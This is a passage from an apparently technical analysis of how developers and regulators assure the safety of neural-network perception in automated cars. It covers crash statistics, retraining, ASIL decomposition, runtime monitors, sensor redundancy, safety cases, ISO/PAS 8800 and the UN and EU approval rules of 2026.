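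None of these results applies to driverless cars in general. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early operations in San Francisco and found more crashes per mile for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. Jang covers all operators but compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across the other's path each made up a much smaller share of the total than among human drivers. But a company's cars could have a favourable mix and still crash more often than people do.

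### The vehicle and its network

Crash rates measure how the whole vehicle performs in its surroundings. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and their performance also depends on maps, planning software, remote assistants and the reactions of other drivers. The count of seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles doesn't show how many pedestrians the camera network missed and another sensor detected. If a carmaker put the same network into a car with only cameras, Waymo's crash record would not apply to that car.

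Many crashes provide little evidence of how well the car recognizes objects. In 28 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was standing still. In Waymo's table, the smallest significant reductions are for rear-end crashes (48% for those with injuries). The IIHS results suggest that other drivers usually cause these crashes by running into the Waymo.

Some errors never appear in crash statistics. Waymo issued a recall in 2025 over a defect that led its vehicles to pass school buses illegally. It knew of no collision linked to the defect, so the illegal passes added nothing to its crash counts. To judge the network, engineers would have to compare its output with what was actually on the street, including on the many days without a crash.

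The public's safety depends on the whole vehicle, and a large reduction in injuries is stronger evidence of safety than any detector score. But Waymo could collect this evidence only after putting the cars on the road, and it says it does not use the comparison to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release.

### Evidence after retraining

Retraining can change every weight in a network, which violates Strigini's condition that the system stay unchanged. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles then starts again from zero. Waymo's 271 million miles come from a succession of software versions, so they don't measure the version now in the cars.

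Suppose a fleet that drives 15 million miles a month gets new software every month. If a version causes no serious injury in its month, the 3/n rule puts its rate below 0.20 per million miles, just under the human rate of 0.21 in Waymo's table. Based on the RAND figure, the company would have to keep the software unchanged for 18 months to show the same for deaths.

Waymo argues that good results build confidence in its process for approving releases. This argument has some merit, because a process that has repeatedly produced safe versions will probably do so again. But the August 2025 release, which made the cars drive past stopped school buses, had gone through the same process.

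Developers look for such setbacks with regression tests, which run the new version on stored cases, including every past failure. They need to compare the results case by case, not only in total. Suppose the old detector misses 300 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 280. The new one may have detected 110 people the old one missed, but missed 90 the old one detected. A net gain of 20 among 200 changes could easily be chance. If 30 of the 90 are wheelchair users, the new version may be worse for them and should probably not be installed in cars.

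The stored cases cover only situations that somebody has already recorded. If developers also train on them, the network can learn those particular images, and passing the test no longer shows how it handles new ones. Developers therefore have to keep some cases out of training permanently.

After these tests, developers can release the software in stages. At first the new version may run in the car without controlling it, while engineers compare its decisions with the old version's. It then drives with a human supervisor, later in a small part of the fleet, and finally in all of it. Waymo takes similar steps when it enters a new city or changes vehicles. In July 2026 it announced that driverless rides in four new cities would at first be open only to employees, and that it was testing a new car model with a specialist on board.

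A small first stage limits how many people a bad version can hurt, but it detects only large changes. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a version twice as dangerous would have a 26% chance of driving its first million miles without an injury crash. Developers therefore also watch for more frequent events, such as hard braking and near misses, but they then have to show that these events predict injuries.

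## Safety architectures around an unverified network

If engineers cannot show that a network is safe enough on its own, they can design the rest of the car so that one wrong output does not cause a crash. For example, they might add a second way of detecting pedestrians, or a simple program that rejects dangerous plans. Engineers can claim credit for such designs under ISO 26262 through a rule called ASIL decomposition.

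### ASIL decomposition

Engineers may divide a safety requirement between two elements and develop them to lower ASILs. According to Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, there are two conditions. Each element must be able to fulfil the requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. The standard permits three splits of ASIL D:

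- C(D) + A(D)
- B(D) + B(D)
- D(D) + QM(D)

The letter in brackets shows the original ASIL, because engineers still have to integrate and test the combined system to that level. If QM (ordinary quality management) counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, every split adds up to 4, though this is only a memory aid.

Suppose the city car has a camera channel and a lidar channel, and either can trigger the brakes. Under B(D) + B(D), engineers develop both to ASIL B. If the camera channel misses a pedestrian, the lidar channel stops the car.

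The argument fails if one cause can defeat both channels. Schildbach lists protections for programs that share a computer: separate memory areas, a watchdog that enforces the timing of each task, and checks on the messages between computers. Without them, all software on the computer must meet the highest ASIL assigned to any program on it. These measures stop one program from corrupting another, but two networks can still miss the same pedestrian because neither was trained on images of anyone similar.

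### A network paired with an ASIL B monitor

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) apply decomposition directly to a network. In their proposed framework, FAME, a small program checks the network's outputs against written rules and triggers a safe reaction when the outputs break one. They suggest pairing a network that has an ASIL D function with a monitor developed to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and with a verified way of reaching a safe state.

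They do not specify which ASIL remains for the network. If the monitor has ASIL B, the only split of ASIL D that fits is B(D) + B(D), so the network must also meet ASIL B. This helps little, because developers can use about the same share of software methods on a network at every ASIL. The network can stay at QM only if the monitor is developed to full ASIL D.

An assessor could also object that the monitor does not fulfil the requirement on its own. It can stop the car when the network's output looks wrong, but it cannot detect a pedestrian the network missed.

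### A complex planner with a simple checker

Engineers have long protected computers against hardware faults by running three copies of a calculation and taking the majority result. This does not help with a network's own errors, since three copies give the same wrong answer to the same image. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes an asymmetric alternative, the commander–monitor design, in which a complex unit drives and a different, simpler unit checks it:

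1. The planner, which may be a network, proposes a path.
2. The checker receives the path, the car's own speed and the list of detected objects.
3. It calculates whether the car would keep a safe distance from every object on the list.
4. If so, the car follows the path. Otherwise the checker overrides the planner and brakes.

The best-known rules for such a checker are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS assumes a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum following distance as

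d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead)

Here v_r is the rear car's speed, v_f is the front car's speed, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_own or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_lead.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking values are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes and has by then reached 22 m/s. It needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is

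21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

An engineer can check every line of this calculation, so the ASIL D software methods suit it well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves mathematically that two cars travelling in the same direction will not collide if the follower makes the required evasive response whenever the gap becomes too small.

The proof depends on the values in the formula. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, its 25 metres of braking distance disappear and the follower needs 81.5 metres. More optimistic values make the rule less disruptive in traffic but weaken the guarantee. Assuming that the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², for example, would cut the required gap from 56.5 to about 26 metres.

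The checker's main weakness is that it relies on the detector's list of objects. Suppose a car has broken down 50 metres ahead and the detector has missed it. The rule requires 81.5 metres to a stationary vehicle, so the situation is already dangerous, but the checker has no speed or distance for the missed car to put into the formula. It therefore approves the planner's path and lets the automated car accelerate.

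The detector also has to find objects early enough. Under the same assumptions, a car travelling at 130 km/h must detect a stationary car from about 219 metres away, and camera detectors are much less accurate at long range.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) observes that traditional monitors often assume that perception is reliable. *Vision Zero* (2019), which favours RSS, also acknowledges this gap. It estimates that a braking system based on RSS and existing sensors could eliminate roughly 99% of front-to-rear accidents, a figure not measured on the road, but lists sensing errors, hardware failures and software bugs among the causes of those that remain.

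### Separate sensor channels

A second sensor that works on a different physical principle may find the car that the camera missed. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the three main types:

| Sensor | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | fine detail, recognises types of object | glare, darkness, bad weather; can only estimate distance |
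| Lidar | accurate distances and shapes | fog, rain, snow, surfaces that absorb the laser light |
| Radar | distance and speed, even in the dark and in most weather | false echoes from reflections, interference from other radars |

Whether the sensors count as independent depends on how engineers combine them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) criticises the traditional approach of merging camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the surroundings. The car then has only one channel, even though its sensors overlap, so an error in the merging software affects everything. The alternative is to build two complete channels, for example one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each good enough to drive safely without the other.

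The car then needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles and reports a non-existent one in 0.1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent:

| Brake if | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| one channel alone reports an obstacle | 1% | 0.1% |
| either of two channels does | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| both of two channels do | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
| at least two of three channels do | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

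The two-out-of-three rule improves both figures, but the carmaker must pay for a third channel. With two channels, the usual safe reaction is to brake if either reports an obstacle in the path, and to slow down if one stops working.

The blind spot of this design is any error that the channels share. Possenti and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption when low sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring, but they name three groups of faults for which it can fail:

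- Software faults can corrupt or delay data before the channels are compared. A camera might keep sending its last good image, so the network continues to see an empty road.
- Calibration faults shift all of a sensor's measurements while the sensor itself appears healthy. The camera and lidar may then place one pedestrian in two different positions.
- Combined faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, can look like ordinary clutter in the scene.

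The faults also need different remedies. Checking image time stamps can reveal a frozen camera, while a calibration fault calls for comparing the sensors with one another. To help developers test such checks, the team released software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded data. One fault delays camera images by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 11 metres. The researchers did not calibrate the severity of the faults against damaged sensors, so developers can use the tool to test how sensitive a system is but not to estimate how often it will fail.

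Extra sensors also cannot correct errors further along the chain, such as the discarded positions in the Tempe collision.

Separate channels are probably the best route to a full ASIL D checker. A lidar and radar channel that meets Salay and Czarnecki's requirement to detect all obstacles could take on the D(D) requirement for avoiding collisions, leaving the camera network at QM(D). This channel would still be difficult to build, because it must ignore steam and blowing plastic bags while still detecting children. It also cannot take over requirements that need a camera, such as stopping at a red light.

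### Monitors for unfamiliar images and implausible outputs

A monitor can also check for signs that the network may be failing. One type measures how far the camera image, or the values inside the network, deviate from what was normal in training. This resembles range supervision for memory faults, but it is meant to detect unusual images rather than hardware faults.

Suppose the training images have an average contrast of 60 brightness levels, with a standard deviation of 12. Fog that lets through a fifth of the light reduces the contrast of an average scene to 12, which is four standard deviations below the mean. If the monitor's limit is three standard deviations, it raises an alarm, and the car slows down or prompts a person to take over.

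A pedestrian in a strange costume would not trigger this alarm, because at 30 metres she covers less than a thousandth of a two-megapixel image and hardly changes its overall contrast. A monitor that uses the network's internal features can be more sensitive, but Yang and Wang point out that such methods depend on the particular network and dataset and give no fixed guarantee. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* notes that the car must also tell dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. The company is exploring learned prediction models for this task, but those would need their own safety evidence.

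The other type of monitor examines the network's outputs. It might reject a "ghost" vehicle that appears from nowhere, or a pedestrian floating above the road. FAME belongs to this type. Its inputs are the network's labels, scores and boxes, and engineers write its rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how values change over time. One example is

G((distance < 30 and pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](score > 0.8))

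G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds", so whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the score must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A tool converts the rule into a short program.

Yang and Wang suggest that if the network breaks a rule, the car can make a controlled emergency stop, switch to a backup such as a simpler controller without AI, or continue at lower speed with a larger following distance.

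The FAME monitor was tested in the CARLA simulator with the pedestrian detector YOLOv4. The rule required the detector to give any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The detector failed in 31 of 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor detected 29 of those failures (93.5%). In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. It used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

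With so few runs, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval is about 79% to 99% for the detection rate and 0 to 3.6% for the share of runs with a false alarm. If each run lasted 30 seconds, 3.6% would mean about four false alarms an hour.

What the 93.5% measures is also debatable. Yang and Wang logged a failure whenever the detector's output broke the monitor's own rule, whether or not a pedestrian was in danger. In one run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. The monitor flagged this as a failure, although the detector never lost the pedestrian. In a more serious case, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian in 12 consecutive images. The monitor caught this because a person it had been tracking disappeared from the detector's output.

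In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with a high score. Yang and Wang propose a rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian a statue. The monitor can apply this rule in a simulator, where data on which objects are real pedestrians is available, but on the road it would need another sensor. It would also need one to catch a pedestrian the network never detects, because there is no score to check and no earlier track that could vanish.

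### How much correlation reduces the benefit

All these designs work better when their parts fail together less often. Schildbach cites experiments in which teams independently wrote programs for the same task and were still likely to make the same mistakes. Training data can also cause networks to share errors. If two training sets contain no one in a wheelchair, both networks may miss the same wheelchair user, even if different companies trained them.

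Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the effect in a formula. If each of two networks fails with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) ≈ p² + ρ p

With independent failures, ρ is 0 and only p² remains. Take two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, in a car that brakes if either detects someone:

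| Correlation ρ | Missed by both, per million pedestrians | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.25 | 251 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 600 | 1.7 times |

Even a correlation of 0.01 removes most of the benefit. At 0.6, the second detector does not even halve the number of missed pedestrians.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of small CNNs that classify handwritten letters or photographs. It was between 0.71 and 0.74 for networks trained on the same images, and between 0.57 and 0.66 for networks trained on separate ones. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights hardly changed the correlation.

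The correlation was also highest where a second network would have been most useful. It was close to 1 for the images on which the two networks were most certain, so when one was wrong, the other almost always was too. It was between 0.23 and 0.45 for the images on which they were least certain.

The researchers then penalised shared errors during training. A mild penalty improved the combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

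Giving each network a different view of the object helped more. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25. This is weak evidence about cars, as Gottschalk and colleagues say, because a digit seen from two angles differs less than a camera image and a radar echo. Networks using real sensors could therefore be less correlated, but a carmaker would have to measure by how much.

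In the example, redundancy gives its full benefit only if the correlation is no higher than about 0.001. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing with 95% confidence that it is no higher than 0.001 takes about (1.96 / 0.001)² = 3.8 million independent test cases. Under the 3/n rule, 3 million cases without a joint failure would directly show that the pair fails less than once in a million cases. A team that has to prove independence by testing therefore saves no test data by using redundancy.

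Voting cannot correct an error that every detector makes. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) propose measuring the share of objects that at least one detector gets right and the share that all of them get right. Neither measure depends on the voting rule. Suppose two detectors process a scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. The measures are then 2/3 and 1/3. No voting rule can score above 2/3, because none can recover the dog. A carmaker can use the gap between the two measures to choose detectors that make different mistakes.

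### Stopping on a motorway

Most monitors stop the car when they detect a problem. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that become safe when they switch off. If a lane-keeping assistant switches off, the driver keeps steering. An automated car has no driver to take over, so it must be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. Schildbach expected the standard's 2018 edition to address this by treating availability as a property of the system.

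Braking to a halt is often acceptable on a quiet city street, but on a motorway the stationary car becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 147 metres before stopping. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 120 metres away, the driver hits it at about 70 km/h.

Pulling onto the hard shoulder would be safer than stopping in the lane, but it takes time. Slowing from 130 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 18 seconds and 326 metres, during which the car has to follow the lane and check for vehicles beside and behind it. If the monitor has just rejected the main network's output, another system must do this, so a checker that can only brake is not enough. The backup needs its own recognition and planning, and the more it can do, the more it resembles the main network, which the engineers could not show to be safe.

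### Braking for nothing

A car that stops for no reason also endangers the people behind it. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s, with a human driver following 20 metres behind at the same speed, and a false alarm makes it brake at 8 m/s². It stops in 25 metres. The human driver reacts after one second, brakes at 7 m/s² and needs 48.6 metres to stop, but has only 45. The cars collide at about 25 km/h. If the automated car had braked at 4 m/s², the driver behind could have stopped in time.

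False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones because dangerous failures are rare. Suppose a network fails dangerously in one of every 100,000 scenes, and a monitor detects 94% of these failures but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other scenes. In a million scenes, the monitor will raise about nine correct alarms and 1,000 false ones.

Developers can reduce this problem by making the car wait for a second image or another sensor to confirm the alarm, but waiting leaves less time to brake, as the one-second delay in Uber's test car did. It is often better for the car to brake gently at the first alarm and fully once another channel confirms the obstacle.

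The hazard analysis must treat needless braking as a separate hazard with its own safety goal and ASIL. If that ASIL is high, engineers have to show both that the monitor detects the network's failures and that it rarely brakes needlessly, and they may find that no alarm threshold meets both goals.

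## Safety cases, AI standards and vehicle approval

The engineers of the city car may now have test results, a few proofs about small changes to images, simulated and real mileage, and a lidar channel that can brake on its own. None of these alone shows that the car is safe enough around pedestrians, so the engineers combine them in a safety case, a written argument that an assessor can check for weak points.

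### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its operational design domain. The engineers divide this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports each small claim, and why the small claims together are enough for the main one. An honest safety case also records the doubts that remain. With invented evidence, part of it might look like this:

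| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The camera network finds 97% of pedestrians in time to stop | 20,000 encounters kept out of training | Rare kinds of people may be missing from the test |
| The lidar channel stops the car for nearly all the others | Track tests and a count of joint misses | The track had no heavy rain |
| The car's computer runs the network exactly as tested | Timing and fault-injection results | Other programs may slow it more than the tests did |
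| The company will notice new kinds of failure | A plan for collecting data from the fleet | Cars cannot report a person no sensor detected |

An assessor could accept all the evidence in a safety case and still reject its main claim, perhaps because nobody considered pedestrians behind a reversing car. A safety case therefore differs from a valid proof, whose conclusion must be true if its assumptions are. The assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and the safety case shows what that judgement depends on.

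Doubts about the individual claims in a safety case also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of four claims, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten claims it is 60%. Engineers can seldom use real numbers in this calculation, because nobody can measure, for example, how likely it is that a list of rare types of pedestrian is complete.

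### ISO/PAS 8800 and its neighbours

Several documents tell developers what such an argument should contain:

| Document | Subject | Use for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm without a malfunction | Finding conditions, such as glare, that expose a weakness |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Requirements, data, tests and the argument for the AI part |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Safety of a whole ADS | An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving |
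| UL 4600 (2020) | Safety cases for autonomous products | A long list of topics the case must cover, without a pass mark for driving performance |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the standard most relevant to CNNs. Its introduction describes it as tailoring or extending ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Developers have to trace each AI requirement to a vehicle safety requirement, justify their choice of technology, manage their data throughout its life cycle and set a pass criterion for every test. They also have to plan how they will monitor the system once it is on the road.

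The document does not set an acceptable error rate. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore make its own assurance argument, the part of the safety case that deals with the AI. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 still cover the hazard analysis. The document covers machine learning in general and, according to ISO's summary, does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

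An annex discusses how to identify software units within a neural network, one of the questions that Swedish engineers left open in 2018. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance that developers need not follow.

ISO publishes a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) when an industry needs guidance quickly. A PAS requires less agreement than an International Standard. After six years at most, ISO must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. ISO already lists this one as due for revision.

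### A stop-sign detector from requirement to test

For the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through the document with a network that detects road signs. Stop signs are his main example:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Component | Correct detection in 95% of images when a sign is within 80 metres, and a position within 1.2 metres of the true one |
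| Network | A mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, in all listed kinds of weather, light and damage |
| Data | Images like those from the car's own camera, equally many of each sign, and every workable combination of conditions |

The 80-metre distance has to leave room for a comfortable stop, and the 95% detection rate is based on the number of chances the car has to see each sign. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds and records 58 images at ten per second. The network should detect the sign in about 55 of them.

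As with pedestrians, an error rate per image can hide signs that the network misses in every image. If one sign in 20 is like this, a car that passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles misses five of them completely, so developers need to count signs as well as images.

Hawkins also sets a requirement against false detections, which seems to mean that the network must report no stop sign in at least 99% of the images without one. At ten images a second, that allows one false detection every ten seconds on average, so the tracking software has to filter these out.

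The step from component requirements to network requirements is the weakest. Hawkins combines the separate requirements into the mAP and says that developers must justify why 0.90 is high enough. For example, suppose a detector finds 90% of the stop signs within 80 metres without any false alarms, but misses the other 10% at every threshold. Its average precision for stop signs is exactly 0.90, so it passes, although the component requirement is 95%. Hawkins says the position requirement can be checked by calculating distances from the video images, but doesn't give the calculation.

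### The data and the fog test

The list of conditions has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Even one image of every class in every combination would take 74,304, though some combinations, such as dense fog with strong glare, may not occur in practice.

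The developers in the example therefore fill gaps with artificial images. They find too few pictures of heavy rain, so they create more with generative AI. They also use generative AI for glare and simple formulas for fog. They remove signs that don't exist in Britain, where the car will drive, and argue that the German camera is comparable to the car's own. An assessor can question each of these decisions because the developers have written them down.

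People who took no part in development then create a separate set of images for the final test, with extra examples of the hardest conditions. The chosen network keeps its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5. Hawkins says the network should be no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The published curve compares the network only with the 0.90 limit, so the developers would still need to measure how well people see stop signs in the same haze.

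If the network fails in fog above a certain density, the developers can collect more data, add another safety measure or restrict the car to thinner fog. A restricted car has to recognise when the fog is too thick, and the software that does this needs its own evidence.

The example ends with this test, after one round of development, but ISO/PAS 8800 also has a chapter on collecting data from the road, assessing new risks, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the AI. For example, a car could report every place where its map shows a stop sign and the network finds none. Engineers would learn about many missed signs this way, but not about new signs that are also missing from the map.

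Engineers can also easily specify what the network should find, because the law defines a stop sign's shape, colour and text. Developers who followed the same steps for pedestrians would have no such definition, so they would have to argue that their images represent pedestrians well enough.

### What a certificate covers

Suppliers often advertise chips or software as certified to ASIL D. In January 2025, for example, NVIDIA announced that its operating system for cars, DriveOS 6.0, conformed to ISO 26262 at ASIL D, although it had not yet received the certificate. NVIDIA also said that the testing company TÜV SÜD had certified its engineering processes under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. Another testing company, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed NVIDIA's driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems, which mainly concern its design, its documentation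 and how it handles faults.

A certified operating system can keep one program from overwriting another's memory, and a certified chip detects most of its own hardware faults. An assessor who certifies a process checks that the engineers work in an orderly way. These certificates are useful, but none of them requires anyone to measure how many pedestrians a network detects, so a fully certified computer can still run a bad detector.

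Suppliers also certify such parts before they know which car will use them, so the certificate depends on assumptions about the rest of the vehicle. The carmaker has to check that its design meets those assumptions. NVIDIA's Halos SAFE, part of the company's Halos safety programme, is reportedly not itself a certification.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments decide whether a car may go on the road, but they had no common rules for driverless systems in general until 2026. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted the first such rules on 24 June, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It adopted two texts with largely the same content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, because two international agreements govern vehicle rules.

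The draft compares the ADS with a "competent and careful human driver", according to Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation that commented on it. Manufacturers have four main duties:

- They must run a safety management system, which means a set of responsibilities and procedures for the whole life of the ADS. UN News (2026) reports that auditors have to check it.
- They must submit a safety case for the ADS.
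- They must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that their test environments are credible. A simulator like the one that hid PilotNet's faults should fail this check.
- They must monitor the cars in use, notify the authorities of critical occurrences quickly and report on general trends at regular intervals.

A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained in March that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN working papers. This suits learned components, which lack a complete specification, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement. Consumer Reports called the human driver insufficient as a benchmark without objective criteria. In draft guidance on the rules, the competent driver is a general concept, and manufacturers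 are expected to explain how they apply it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Two manufacturers could therefore choose different levels of competence, and the authority would have to decide whether both are acceptable.

Britain has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

In-service monitoring could reveal problems before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Its measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, an ADS usually takes such distances from its own list of detected objects, so a near miss with a pedestrian it never detected might not be counted.

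### When the rules take effect

Press reports have given dates from about a month after the vote to January 2027. The two texts follow different procedures.

The United Nations (2026) sent the formal notification of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement then have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, which should be about 30 January 2027. The secretary of the responsible working party also expects it to enter into force in January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A country can still announce that it won't apply the regulation from that date.

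A GTR has no such waiting period. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the vote itself establishes the GTR, and that each country in the 1998 agreement is then expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't must tell WP.29 why. GTR No. 26 has therefore existed since June, but carmakers do not have to follow it until a country turns it into law. China said in January that its regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

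### Learned components in the UN rules

Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the rules technology neutral. A manufacturer has to make the same kind of safety case whether people wrote the driving software or a neural network learned it. This keeps the rules usable as technology changes, but gives an assessor little help with weaknesses particular to neural networks.

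The drafting group has left systems that use end-to-end AI to a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029. In October 2026 Japan suggested identifying the issues first, then discussing whether these systems need requirements of their own, and only then changing the text. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's concerns as limited insight into how such a system makes decisions, and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident.

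The Netherlands has proposed a different approach, an "AI management system". Authorities would check how a company handles its data, trains and tests its models, and controls changes, rather than prescribe tests for the AI in a particular product or reapprove a model after every update. This would save a lot of work when networks change every month. But a company with good procedures can still release a bad update, as Waymo's school bus recall showed.

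Another British paper considers whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as they do with tyres. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers. The paper notes that the requirements are hard to divide, that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The network would also still need testing in each vehicle, because cameras sit at different heights.

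### Type approval and self-certification

In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a type of vehicle. An authority in one country examines the documents and test results, and the other countries generally accept its decision. The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. These rules, published on EUR-Lex, set performance requirements and tests, and also require the manufacturer to provide documents demonstrating that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable safety risks.

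In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA mostly steps in afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Consumer Reports warns that under this system safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and asks for an independent assessment. It also wants companies to report how far their cars have driven.

NHTSA does not yet require a safety case. In July 2026 it began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until July 2027.

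In a Consumer Reports survey, 79% of US adults supported a "vision test" requiring automated cars to detect people and objects as well as a human driver does. For a human driver, reading a few letters is enough, because anyone who can see them can also recognise a pedestrian. A network that can read letters can't necessarily recognise a pedestrian, so a vision test for cars would need a far larger sample of images not used in training.

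The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including rules on training data, documentation and robustness, but Article 2 exempts products under the vehicle type-approval laws from nearly all of them. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI that serves as a safety component. If the Commission adds them to those rules, carmakers will have to meet them through type approval.

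### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) has come to Europe as a driver-assistance system, so it falls under UN Regulation No. 171 instead of No. 185. UNECE (2024), the UN body that hosts WP.29, treats systems under No. 171 as Level 2.

Existing rules for driver assistance don't fit end-to-end networks well. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) give two reasons in *ADAS L2 developments*, a general presentation for the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. It is sometimes impractical to hold such a network to specific limits. Traditional tests also assume repeatable results, but even with a frozen network, no two runs on a test track produce exactly the same images.

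Article 39 of the EU type-approval regulation allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer must explain why its system can't meet the normal rules and present test results showing that the system is at least as safe as those rules require. According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, the authority audits the company, reviews the safety concept and the simulator, and tests the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, it keeps monitoring the system and examines how software updates affect the exemptions.

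RDW has approved Tesla's system in this way. Tesla had argued in November 2025 that some of the existing rules were outdated, and that changing its software to comply would make it unsafe or unusable in many situations. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, objects to the approval. An outsider can't tell from the exemption procedure alone whether the system is as safe as the normal rules require, so the test results matter a great deal.

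An Article 39 approval is at first valid only in the country that granted it, though other countries may accept it. To extend the approval to the whole EU, the Commission needs the support of member states in a committee, normally at least 15 of the 27 with 65% of the population. The vote on Tesla's system might come on 15 December 2026. If the Commission refuses, the national approval ends six months later.

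Supervision changes what the manufacturer has to show. Put simply,

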